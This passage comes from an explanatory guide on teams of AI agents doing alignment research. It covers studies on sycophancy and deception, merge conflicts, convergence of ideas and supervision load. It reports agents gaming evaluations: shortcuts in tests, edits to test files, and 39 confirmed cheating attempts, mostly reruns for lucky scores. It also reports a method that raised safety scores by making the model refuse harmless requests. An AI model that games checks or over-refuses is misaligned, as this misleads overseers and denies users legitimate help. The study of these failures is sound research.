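Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could use AI to search for papers and help with writing, but the idea had to be their own. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea, trained the model with three random seeds and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

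The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. This average includes three failures where no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours.

The size of the agents' lead depends on which results are compared. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human ideas closed 20% on average. But the agents' average includes only the best method from each run, while the human average includes every idea. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

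The researchers also couldn't revise their plans, because they submitted them without seeing how they scored, while an agent could try something, read the result and adjust. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have done well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the two results as directly comparable. They suggest having agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

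The best human and agent methods for reducing deception both train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure, using its own answers as the examples. The human plan concentrates on questions where the model had given in. The agents' method adds pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one, so the model learns to accept the true statement and correct the false one rather than contradict whatever the user says. The human plan also guarded against automatic contradiction, by including examples where the pressure favoured the true answer. The agents used repeated attempts to refine an approach much like the human one, and a researcher who could run the experiment many times might have made similar refinements.

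### Larger models and a stronger Claude

Fixing one failure can make another worse, so Chen and colleagues also had agents work on ten kinds of harm at once. They used two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. A team of twelve agents worked on each model for a week, and the score came from Petri rather than public benchmarks. Both models improved on all ten. The team on the larger model found its best method on about the fourth day, and another 112 attempts over the next 80 hours produced nothing better.

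The easiest way to raise this score was to make the model refuse more requests. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but it also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had decided in advance to reject methods that did this, so the best method they accepted scored only 21.6. A team without this rule would have chosen the less helpful model and reported more than twice the improvement. Of the 73 attempts that Chen and colleagues rejected, 69 broke this rule.

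Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to what Anthropic might eventually want from automated researchers, which is for one Claude model to align a stronger successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, saved partway through training. This version had been trained on some alignment-related examples but hadn't received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. It also had to avoid making any of the ten failures significantly worse.

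After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri result. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5's solution used only about 2,400 training examples, made from simple templates and public datasets.

This result is promising, but it doesn't mean that 2,400 examples could replace Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the same Petri score that the comparison uses, and Anthropic also has to prevent problems outside the ten failures, such as political bias. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Sonnet 5 was also only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 to Opus's 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. So the experiment shows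 little about whether a much weaker model could do the same.

### The work left to people

In both studies, people chose a problem that agents could work on on their own. Anthropic describes weak-to-strong supervision as unusually well suited to automation because it has a single, objective measure of success. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks, and models that still had room to improve. They excluded benchmarks where the untrained model scored above 0.9, because there was little left to gain, or below 0.05, because the model might be unable to do the task.

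People also had to check the tests. For each benchmark in the August study, they read about 25 questions and 25 of a model's responses to check that the recorded answers were correct and that the questions brought out the behaviour they wanted to measure, rather than confusing the model. In the April study, Wen and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that a model couldn't guess whether a program was correct from the difficulty alone. The agents still found shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted, and people had to decide which results to disqualify.

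Wen and colleagues report that understanding and checking the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have. They expect designing good evaluations to replace generating and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. This is plausible for problems like theirs, where a training run takes less than two hours and a server can score the result. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may only appear after an agent has worked for days, which would make each attempt much slower. Other failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so a team of agents would have no score to raise.

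The choice of tests also affects how much confidence the results deserve. Bowkis and colleagues warn that automated alignment research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe. In the first version of their report, Chen and colleagues argued that their study was less exposed to this danger because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. In the revised version, they instead credit evaluations specified in advance. The revised claim is more careful, because fallible people still chose those evaluations. If the sycophancy benchmarks rewarded a model for contradicting everyone, five agents could spend 48 hours raising its score by making it more argumentative.

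## Combining the agents' changes without breaking the study

The agents in Anthropic's two studies couldn't change the test that scored them, because a separate system ran it. A researcher steering six agents by hand may keep the training scripts, the scoring script and the results in one repository, where one agent can change something that another relies on. The contract for the sycophancy project forbids changes to the scoring script, because such a change could compromise the study without anyone noticing.

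### Merge conflicts and semantic conflicts

Suppose two agents find that the model's answers get cut off because a shared settings file limits them to 256 tokens. One agent raises the limit to 512 on its branch, and the other raises it to 1,024 on its own. The first branch merges without trouble. When the second is merged, Git reports a conflict and stops until someone chooses a limit, so nobody can overlook the disagreement, though resolving it takes some time.

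A semantic conflict is harder to notice. Suppose one agent reads transcripts and sees that the model often avoids disagreeing by changing the subject. The agent edits the scoring script so that evasive answers also count as sycophantic, and uses the new script to score the remedy that trains on pairs of answers. Meanwhile, another agent, whose worktree still has the old script, tests the remedy that steers the model's activations. The two branches change different files, so Git combines them without a warning.

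| Result on 200 questions | Steering | Training on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to the user | 70 | 60 |
| Evades the question | 50 | 30 |
| Corrects the user | 80 | 110 |
| Score under the old definition | 65% | 70% |
| Score under the new definition | 40% | 55% |

The merged results show 65% for steering and 55% for training on pairs. Steering seems ten points better, although it is worse under either definition.

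*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives a similar example from ordinary software. One agent makes a price service faster by caching prices, and changes the existing update function to clear the old copy. Another agent, unaware of the cache, adds a function that updates many prices at once. Each change works alone, but with both in place the service still quotes 100 after the price has dropped to 80.

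*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) places a third kind, build conflicts, between these two. In a build conflict, the changes merge but the program no longer compiles. A compiler catches build conflicts, and a good test would catch the stale price, but nothing catches the error in the sycophancy results, because 65% and 55% are both plausible scores.

Merge conflicts are common. In the simulated merges of *AgenticFlict* (2026), 27.67% of coding agents' pull requests had one, and small pull requests had far fewer than large ones. Estimates for semantic conflicts vary widely. *CodeCRDT* (2025) reports a rate of 5% to 10% in a system where agents edit a shared text that always merges automatically. Xia and colleagues had agents independently reimplement 417 pairs of changes that people had reviewed and merged into Django, a web framework. A test passed with each change alone but failed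 with both in only one of 834 runs. But when the researchers altered a Django function that an agent's new code had to call, GPT-5.5's code failed in 105 of 108 runs.

Review had probably removed most conflicts from the first set of tasks, and Xia and colleagues designed the second set to cause them. Neither rate shows how often agents spoil one another's experiments.

### Collisions outside the code

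Git only manages files in the repository, so the six agents can still collide over graphics processors, storage and downloaded data.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents a virtual machine each but had them all train models on one cluster of 64 graphics processors. Each agent could hold up to 16 at a time, so together they could request 160. Dealing with memory errors, storage quotas, job limits and queues took up much of the agents' time. Crowding can also affect results. If an agent runs out of memory and halves the number of examples the model learns from at each step, its remedy may score differently for a reason unrelated to sycophancy.

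More agents don't always keep the processors busier. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a run with over a thousand agent sessions writing programs for graphics processors. Each agent had to lock a processor before using it, and kept the lock while compiling code elsewhere and waiting 12 to 15 seconds for a command line to start. Every processor was locked and had about five requests waiting, but the processors were only about 13% busy. A restart that moved compilation out of the locked period and included several other fixes let the same processors evaluate 3.6 times as many programs an hour.

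A simple program can assign processors more reliably than the agents can. In *AlphaLab* (2026), a dispatcher that doesn't use a language model tracks free processors and gives each one to the next experiment in the queue.

Files outside Git need similar care. If two agents save their scores as "latest results" in a shared folder, the second file replaces the first. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) avoids this by giving each worker its own folder for every run and sharing conclusions only between research cycles. If one agent removes duplicates from a downloaded dataset and saves it under the original name, the next agent trains on the altered data as if it were the original. A researcher can prevent this by making the original dataset read-only and requiring a new name for every altered copy.

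### Separate workspaces

The first remedy is to give each agent its own worktree. Elasky's *A Scalable Workflow for Herding AI Agents Toward Your Goals* adds four rules: install the project's software in each worktree, give each local server its own port, never edit the main copy directly, and merge the latest shared code into a branch before submitting it.

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) tested whether agents need separate worktrees or can share a folder if a manager agent tells them to keep their work separate. The manager divided each task between two agents on PaperBench, where they write code to reproduce a published paper, and among four on Commit0-Lite, where they write Python libraries. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

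| Arrangement | PaperBench score | Commit0-Lite score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.2 | 53.1 |
| Several agents in one folder, told not to interfere | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| Several agents in separate worktrees | 63.3 | 59.1 |

On PaperBench, agents sharing a folder did worse than a single agent. Geng and Neubig suggest that the manager can use a library's existing files to decide how to divide the work, but has to work out the structure itself when starting from a paper. The manager often has to do the same with research code.

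Even with worktrees, the teams took longer than the single agent on both benchmarks and cost two to four times as much, partly because their changes still had to be merged and tested one after another. On Commit0-Lite, eight agents did worse than four.

Worktrees also only delay conflicts between agents' changes. In the sycophancy example, one agent was still using the old scoring script because each agent had its own worktree.

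### Scopes and merge order

The researcher can also decide in advance which files each agent may change. Geng and Neubig's manager gives files that depend on one another to the same agent, and marks some shared files as off limits to everyone. In the sycophancy project, each remedy has its own folder, and one agent or the researcher should own the settings file.

Someone also has to be responsible for connecting the parts. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) describe a team of agents that built an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core and assigned each of nine libraries to a subagent. A single agent's version passed 76 tests that the team's version failed. Of those tests, 69 needed a link between the core and two of the libraries, and no agent on the team had written it. In the sycophancy project, the equivalent might be the format used to report every remedy's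 scores.

When one task uses something that another task changes, the change should merge first. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, treats this as a scheduling problem. Each task comes with a list of the files it will write and the files it uses. A planner then draws an arrow from task i to task j whenever

(files i writes) ∩ (files j uses) ≠ ∅

which means that i changes something j relies on. Suppose the researcher lists four tasks in this order:

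| Task | Writes | Uses | Batch | Merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the remedies | Comparison script | Scoring script, pairs folder | 1 | Fourth |
| Train on pairs | Pairs folder | Scoring script | 1 | Third |
| Count evasive answers | Scoring script | Nothing | 1 | First |
| Record answer lengths | Scoring script | Nothing | 2 | Second |

The last two columns are the planner's output. Arrows run from both scoring tasks to the training task and the comparison, and from the training task to the comparison. The planner finds the merge order by repeatedly taking the first remaining task in the list that has no arrow from an unmerged task. This puts the two scoring changes first, then the training code, then the comparison.

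The planner then goes through the tasks in merge order and puts each in the earliest batch where no other task writes to the same files. Both scoring tasks write to the scoring script, so they can't run at the same time. The other tasks can start in the first batch. Before they start, the planner tells their agents how the scoring script will change so they can write code for the new version.

The agent training on pairs can write its code in the first batch, but it shouldn't record a final score until both scoring changes have merged. Muku's planner schedules edits and merges, so the researcher has to add this rule about experiments to the contract.

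If the lists are accurate and no two tasks depend on each other, the schedule rules out merge conflicts and never merges a task before the changes it relies on. But the researcher may not know in advance which files an agent will need. Muku wrote the lists by hand, and the planner can't yet work them out from a task's description.

### Planning compared with warnings

Muku compared three conditions on a benchmark called NP-Bench. In the first, agents had no information about one another. In the second, a system detected changes to files relevant to an agent and warned that agent that a teammate might be editing them. In the third, the planner gave agents their scopes, the merge order and the details of any change they would have to adapt to.

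In nine scripted scenarios, a program stood in for the agents and Git merged their changes. Muku then ran real agents on a task where one agent replaces an invoice field in dollars with a new one in cents, while another writes code to add up invoices. The two changes merge without a conflict, but the total is wrong unless the second agent uses the new field.

| Result | No coordination | Detection | Planning |
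|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted scenarios that worked after merging | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Merge conflicts in those scenarios | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Invoice task, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Invoice task, GPT-5-Codex | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Invoice task, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

In the scripted scenarios, warnings helped when one agent worked after another, but came too late when agents worked at the same time. On the invoice task, agents warned that something might change still used the old field. Planning succeeded in all 15 runs with Opus 4.8. The other two models had only five runs each.

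The planned agents received more exact information and received it earlier, so the invoice task doesn't show how much the schedule itself helped. Muku made the warnings vague to match what such systems usually send. The information may have mattered most. When Xia and colleagues gave agents a short message describing the other agent's finished change, it rescued 82% of the runs on their altered Django functions. For the sycophancy project, "someone may be editing the scoring script" is therefore a poor message. It would be better to tell the other agents that evasive answers now count as sycophantic, and which version of the script to use.

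This only works if the agents mostly follow the plan. In a separate test, Muku told five Opus 4.8 agents to stay out of a file that another agent owned, and all five did.

### Freezing the evaluation

A researcher can avoid the worst semantic conflicts by freezing the evaluation while the agents work. This includes the scoring script, the questions, the limit on answer length, and the version and instructions of any model that grades the answers, because changing any of these can affect the score.

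Xia and colleagues first tested each agent's change on the tests for its own task, but tested the combined changes on the tests for both tasks. If one change broke the other task's tests by itself, the failure showed up only in the combined version and looked like a conflict. Some agents had also edited the test files. When they checked their results, Xia and colleagues discarded those edits and ran the same tests on every version, and nearly all the apparent conflicts in the reviewed Django pairs disappeared.

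Sometimes the researcher will have a good reason to change the evaluation, such as counting evasive answers as sycophantic, which may well be an improvement. To change it safely, the researcher can save every answer the models give, store the evaluation's version next to each score, and have the comparison script stop with an error if the versions differ. If the definition of sycophancy changes, the scoring script can then rescore all the saved answers without any models being retrained. Raising the limit on answer length takes more compute, because the models have to answer the questions again.

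### An agent that reconciles changes

If two changes still conflict, another agent can try to combine them. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues tested this in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), using pairs of programming tasks chosen because the tasks interact. In contradictory pairs, the two tasks need different changes to the same code. For example, one agent must tighten a function that checks variable names, while the other must make it accept names with dots. In complementary pairs, the agents write different parts that have to fit together, such as a function that looks something up and the code that uses the result.

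Two Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked at the same time on each of 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. The study then combined their changes in three ways: applying both sets of edits together, using Git's merge, and having a separate model resolve any conflicts. The table gives the percentage of pairs whose combined code passed the tests, with contradictory pairs first.

| What the agents know | Both edits applied | Git merge | Reconciling model |
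|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about each other | 10 / 51 | 14 / 54 | 16 / 54 |
| That another agent exists | 16 / 46 | 18 / 49 | 26 / 57 |
| Can exchange messages in a shared file | 16 / 51 | 14 / 57 | 20 / 63 |
| Must agree on changes in a shared file | 16 / 60 | 16 / 69 | 22 / 71 |
| Must agree on changes through private inboxes | 22 / 63 | 22 / 69 | 32 / 77 |
| Each other's task, and can exchange messages | 38 / 71 | 50 / 80 | 56 / 80 |

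With Opus 4.8, the reconciling model's gains over Git were not statistically significant. It helped more with six other combinations of models and coding tools, raising the average from 9% to 19% on contradictory pairs whose agents knew nothing about each other. Whether the agents knew each other's task made a much larger difference than the reconciling model did.

Messages often arrived in time, but agents left about a third of them unread and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Even agents that agreed on a design sometimes left the merging to each other, or made small style changes that caused a new conflict.

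Simpler arrangements worked better. One agent given both tasks succeeded on 62% of contradictory pairs and 86% of complementary ones. Two agents working one after the other succeeded on 54% and 77%, using about the same number of tokens as two agents working at once. Showing the second agent the history of the first one's edits did not help. Agents tended to mistake those edits for a failed attempt at their own task and replace them.

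Mediratta and colleagues wanted to study programmers who don't know what others have asked their agents to do. A single researcher knows all six tasks and can therefore give two closely related ones to the same agent or run them one after the other.

If the researcher uses a reconciling agent, it needs the original instructions as well as the code. In an example from *The Specification Gap* (2026), a reconciling agent with the full specification produced code that passed 30 of 31 tests. Its code passed only two when it had a report of the conflicts but just the names and inputs of the functions. In the sycophancy project, the researcher would give the agent both contracts. The agent can combine two changes to the training code, but if they define sycophancy differently, the researcher has to choose which definition to use.

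### When several agents beat one

Some tasks aren't worth dividing. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu and colleagues compared a single agent with a main agent that could start up to 20 subagents. The agents had to build whole programs and libraries from a description, using 30 random tasks from each of two benchmarks.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed from 67.7% to 70.6% on one benchmark and from 76.2% to 77.4% on the other, at more than three times the cost. At equal cost, a single agent did as well or better. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about seven points on average, so a researcher couldn't tell from one run whether the subagents had helped.

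Subagents were more useful on hard tasks, partly because single agents stopped checking their work too early. On 16 hard tasks where agents could run a finished copy of the program, subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by an average of 8.8 points. Telling a single agent to explore that copy before writing any code added 6.7 points and cost much less. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol checked its work for longer without being told, and subagents added only 2.8 points.

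Lyu and colleagues also ran three hard tasks for many hours. On one, a single agent kept nearly all its code in one file, and a team that divided the code into modules did clearly better even at equal cost. But teams also broke their code more often. In one run, the main agent added an error check that rejected any text followed by a line break, and every import line contained one. The agent then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and didn't notice the problem.

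### Applying this to research code

All these experiments used software tasks. PaperBench comes closest to safety research, but Geng and Neubig had a model grade the code and didn't run the full experiments.

Worktrees, scopes and merge order should work for research code, because a training script has files and dependencies like any other program. The success rates are less likely to apply. Six remedies in separate folders should be easier to combine than the parts of one program, and Mediratta and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs of tasks for their study. But mistakes in research code are harder to detect. Mediratta and colleagues point out that open-ended research has no tests that reliably show whether the combined work is correct.

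After each merge, the researcher can partly test the evaluation by having a program rescore the untrained model's saved answers and compare the result with the recorded score. If the score was 40% and is now 31%, something in the evaluation has changed. The test could miss the new rule about evasive answers if the untrained model never evades a question, so the program should also rescore saved answers from each remedy.

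## Why agents repeat one another

When a researcher gives six agents six different remedies, the agents start out doing different work, but teams that choose their own experiments often repeat themselves. In accidental duplication, two agents run the same experiment because neither knows what the other is doing. In convergence, they choose the same idea because they run on the same model, have read the same papers and are trying to raise the same score.

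Accidental duplication is easier to prevent than convergence. In Anthropic's August study, agents posted each method's result to a shared forum after training and scoring, so two agents could start the same method within the same half hour. If agents also post their plans before they start, the others can choose something else. Posting plans does less to prevent convergence, because an agent can read them and still prefer a slight variation on what everyone else is doing.

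One alignment researcher, who has tried every version of Claude Opus and GPT from the past year, finds that most agents given the same question take very similar approaches, even if they name them differently. Their literature searches turn up the same three to five papers. An agent that starts from the researcher's own observation may explore it briefly and then return to the usual approach. This convergence is probably the researcher's main reason for not leaving the agents alone. When another group of alignment researchers reran two of their projects, the new teams of agents also settled on the same strategies as before, in one case with a different Claude model.

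Models were already repeating themselves in 2024. New Atlas' *AIs generate more novel and exciting research ideas than human experts* describes an experiment from that year in which expert reviewers rated a model's research ideas as more novel, on average, than those of 49 human experts. But the model soon began to repeat ideas, even when told not to. Each idea can therefore seem original even though the whole set has little variety.

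### What repetition costs

Suppose each approach to a problem has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others, and any agent that tries a working approach succeeds. The chance that at least one of k approaches works is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.1)^k

If each approach has an independent 10% chance of working, nine agents on nine approaches have a 61% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61), while nine agents split between two approaches have a 19% chance. The average number of successful agents is 0.9 either way, but with two approaches the successes come in groups of four or five agents that have all found the same thing.

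Shannon entropy measures how evenly a team spreads over different approaches. If pᵢ is the share of agents using approach i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If nine agents each choose a different approach, every approach has a share of 1/9 and the entropy H is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. If seven agents choose the same approach and the other two each choose their own, H = (7/9) log₂(9/7) + 2 × (1/9) log₂ 9 ≈ 0.99 bits. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally popular approaches that would have the same entropy, which is about two in the second case.

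| How nine agents divide | Approaches tried | Entropy | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on each | 9 | 3.17 bits | 61% |
| 7, 1 and 1 | 3 | 0.99 bits | 27% |
| 5 and 4 | 2 | 0.99 bits | 19% |
| All on one | 1 | 0 bits | 10% |

Nine agents split 7-1-1 across three approaches have almost the same entropy as nine split 5-4 across two, but the 7-1-1 team has a better chance of success because it includes a third approach. Entropy measures how concentrated a team is, and can understate the value of one agent trying something different. Entropy also depends on how broadly someone defines an approach.

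### Assigned directions in April

In the April comparison of nine AARs with different vague directions and nine without any, Wen and colleagues also had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering, ensembles of several models, and self-training, where a model learns from its own answers. They measured the diversity of ideas at each step by calculating the entropy of the families across the agents still working.

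The team without directions quickly narrowed to a few families of methods, such as self-training. The directions kept the other team's work more varied, which may be why that team did better.

The pool of specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance didn't produce the same variety. It leaned heavily towards a few directions, again including self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it.

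Wen and colleagues also discuss evolutionary search, in which a program selects ideas by their scores and alters them to make new ones. The program can be set to favour neglected approaches, but the only result it uses from each experiment is the score. If a good method fails because its training became unstable, the program may abandon the whole approach, whereas an agent can read the training log, correct the setting that caused the problem and try again.

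The comparison's main weakness is that it had only one team per condition. Wen and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their entropy figures by resampling the agents within each team. But those agents read one another's findings, so one lucky discovery could have helped all nine. Resampling them can't show how much a second team's results would have differed.

### Human ideas in August

In the August comparison, runs that started from a human idea did no better than runs without one. But all the agents in a team started from the same idea, so the comparison didn't test whether giving agents different ideas helps.

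Chen and colleagues ran a separate test of variety on jailbreaks, with seven runs for each of three kinds of team. Some teams had no human idea, some had one idea shared by all five agents, and some had a different idea for each agent. The teams with no human idea scored slightly higher, but the scores were too close to show a difference between the three kinds.

Teams with five ideas started out more diverse than teams sharing one idea, at 1.9 bits compared with 1.5, or about 3.7 equally popular approaches compared with 2.8. An even spread over the eight families of jailbreak defence would have given 3 bits. The difference between the teams disappeared within about 20 methods, or four per agent. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, which is little more than one approach.

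Other teams converged too. Following a 2023 paper, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had generated itself. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each failure. The agents in a team also shared a literature survey, which would have pointed them towards the same papers.

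The sycophancy search was broader than the 98% figure suggests. About three quarters of the methods, including the winning one, also adjusted the model's internal activations, so two agents in the same family could run quite different experiments. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents began by training the model to imitate example answers, then moved together to preference optimisation about halfway through because it worked better.

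Chen and colleagues also report that diversity did not track performance. Across the ten failures, diversity stayed roughly flat or declined slightly while the best score kept improving. This is only weak evidence that diversity doesn't matter, because the best score so far can never go down. Teams also reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run, when the search was still fairly diverse, but this doesn't prove that diversity helps, since the first improvements are usually the easiest to find.

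In two further experiments, Chen and colleagues forced the agents to be more original. A Claude model with web search judged how surprising each proposal was, and only those rated above 60 out of 100 went on to training. On sycophancy, the best method closed 34% of the gap with this filter and 23% without it. On power seeking, the best method closed 41% with or without the filter.

The results were less consistent in Petri, the tool that tests models in invented situations. The more surprising method for reducing power-seeking made the model much safer than the ordinary method did, but the more surprising one for sycophancy did worse than its ordinary counterpart and left the model barely better than before training. A researcher could use such a filter to find methods that agents would otherwise overlook, but would still have to test whether they work.

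### Why the two studies disagree

Chance may explain part of the difference. April had only one team per condition, so a lucky team with directions or an unlucky team without them could have produced the whole result. The seven runs per condition in August are stronger evidence, but only for jailbreaks.

A more important difference may be how long the agents' methods stayed different. The directions prevented the collapse in diversity in April, whereas the human ideas delayed it by about four methods per agent in August. The August result therefore shows that different starting points don't help much if the agents soon converge on similar methods, but it doesn't show what would have happened if their methods had stayed different.

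The kind of instruction may have affected how much agents repeated one another. A vague direction such as "use interpretability tools" leaves room for many experiments, so an agent can follow it for days. An agent given a specific idea can test it, decide that it has had a fair try, and move on. The August instructions explicitly allowed agents to move on, and a leaderboard showed every agent which method was winning.

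The problems were also different. Weak-to-strong supervision had no established solution, and the best method the human researchers tuned recovered less than a quarter of the gap. The August failures already had published remedies that partly worked. When one approach is much more promising than the rest, it makes sense for several agents to refine it. The calculation with nine approaches leaves this out, because it gives every approach the same chance of success and counts each as either working or not. The August agents also ran on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8 instead of 4.6, which may have been better at choosing its own direction.

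Assigning agents different vague directions still seems worthwhile when a problem has no known remedy, because the directions take only a few minutes to write. The August results give little reason to ask five experts for detailed ideas when a problem already has a well-studied remedy. A better test would keep agents in separate families for the whole run and repeat the comparison with several teams.

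### Sharing findings

Agents need to share findings to avoid accidental duplication, but sharing can also encourage convergence. Wen and colleagues tried three ways of doing it:

- **Keyword search.** Findings sit in a remote database, and agents look them up by keyword.
- **Remote search by agents.** Agents can search the database more freely through a tool, but in practice they still send it short queries that resemble keywords.
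- **Local copies.** The system copies every finding into each agent's own workspace, where the agent can browse the files.

Local copies worked best because agents could browse them. An agent can only search for something it already suspects exists, but browsing can turn up useful results it wouldn't have known to look for. This lesson also comes from the development logs, not from a full-scale test.

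In August, Chen and colleagues removed the forum and leaderboard from a sycophancy team, so its five agents could no longer see one another's results. The best method in the first 150 closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% for a team with the forum. But this comparison had only one run per condition, and repeated runs of the same condition differed by more than 6.2 points. A team that had a literature survey but no internet access reached 29.4%, about six points above the team with everything. The forum's apparent benefit is no larger than that difference, which few people would take as evidence that internet access makes agents worse.

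Sharing can help when agents build on one another's work. On a public platform for open mathematical problems, agents raised the best known lower bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions from 593 to 604. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. The agents improved the bound through a series of submissions that borrowed ideas from earlier ones. A team that avoided everything its members had already tried would have missed this result.

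The information agents share probably matters too. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes controlled trials in which agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. A researcher could let agents read what others have tried and why it failed, but hide the ranking until later in the run. This would prevent much of the duplication without showing every agent which method to copy, though neither Anthropic study tested it.

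A shared record also needs to be organised. Agents that maintain a knowledge base tend to keep adding notes without merging or deleting old ones, which makes useful findings harder to spot. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* describes a system in which agents write up their findings as papers and a reviewing agent decides which ones enter a shared archive. Other agents can read the abstracts before opening a full paper. Each paper has to explain a result instead of listing experiments, which makes it easier to build on. But if the archive leaves out failed experiments, agents can still repeat them.

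### Few new ideas from 936 agents

The largest study of this problem ran for twelve weeks in 2026. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues followed 936 agents, about two thirds of them running on Claude models, that worked for 35 laboratories. People chose the broad topics and provided the computers, and the agents chose the hypotheses, ran the experiments and wrote 936 studies. The agents also exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had created.

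Times Higher Education reports that 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of human papers (Maier gives 90%). Maier explains that the comparison covers only continual learning, which is about teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. It includes 125 agent studies and 166 human papers from major conferences. Most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves. Only 11% proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 76% of the human papers.

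The human papers had an advantage because major conferences select for new ideas, and nobody selected the agent studies that way. A broader comparison matched 202 agent studies with human preprints, which hadn't necessarily passed any review. Two Gemini models rated both groups with authorship hidden, and the human papers scored only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale. But Gemini may also be a poor judge of novelty, so the real difference may lie between the two results.

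Agents can also lack new ideas without repeating one another, and keeping them apart wouldn't solve that problem. An experiment nobody else has run can still be a minor variation on published work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers reviewed two agent-written papers on topics the reviewers had published on. They rejected both, partly because neither made a novel contribution.

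Without human direction, the 936 agents clustered around small open models and minor variations of existing benchmarks. Small models are cheaper to train, so limited budgets may explain part of this. The agents covered about as many topics as the human researchers, but this is less surprising because people had chosen the broad themes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, cites evidence that research agents explore a narrower range of questions than people, in a discussion of tests on models from 2024 and 2025. These findings suggest that a researcher should choose the questions for a team of agents, even if the agents can choose the methods.

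### Repeating an experiment on purpose

Some repetition is useful because a single attempt can fail for reasons unrelated to the idea. Suppose an idea has a 20% chance of being sound, and an agent gets a sound idea to work half the time. If one agent tries it and fails, there is still an 11% chance that the idea is sound. After three independent failures, the chance falls to 3%. A researcher who considers an idea important might therefore have three agents try it before giving up.

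These attempts have to be independent, but agents on the same model may all make the same mistake. Maier notes that many of the 936 agents shared blind spots for this reason. A replication is more informative if the second agent works from the written description without seeing the first agent's code, and even more so if it runs on another company's model.

Replication was one of the things the 936 agents did well. Some of them recalculated the main findings of earlier studies from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. Gemini rated the agents' studies higher than the human preprints overall, but only because of the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Ratings for the other 34 laboratories' studies did not differ significantly from those for the human work.

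Repeating an experiment is wasteful when the only aim is a luckier score. Of the 39 cheating attempts that Chen and colleagues confirmed, 26 involved rerunning an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. If a method's score varies with a standard deviation of three points, the best of ten identical runs will be about 4.6 points too high on average. The same ten runs would be a useful replication if the agent reported all of them and used their average.

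## How many agents one person can supervise

Every agent in the sycophancy project needs the researcher from time to time to answer a question, correct a mistake, or read a result and decide what to try next. The number of agents the researcher can keep busy depends on how often each one needs attention and how long the researcher spends on it each time. Roboticists who wanted one person to control several robots studied the same problem in the early 2000s, and their formula also applies to research agents.

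### The fan-out rule

The formula uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long an agent can work usefully before it needs the person again. Interaction time is how long the person needs each time, including the time it takes to remember what the agent was doing. Suppose an agent works for 60 minutes and then needs the researcher for 12. Each cycle lasts 72 minutes and takes up a sixth of the researcher's time, so six agents take up all of it. In general,

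share of the person's time per agent = interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

maximum agents = 1 / share = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich named the maximum number of robots one person can supervise at once "fan-out". They defined a robot's neglect time, the time it can be left unattended, as ending when its performance drops below an acceptable level, even if it is still moving. By that definition, an agent that keeps adjusting a remedy long after the remedy has stopped improving has used up its neglect time, although it still looks busy.

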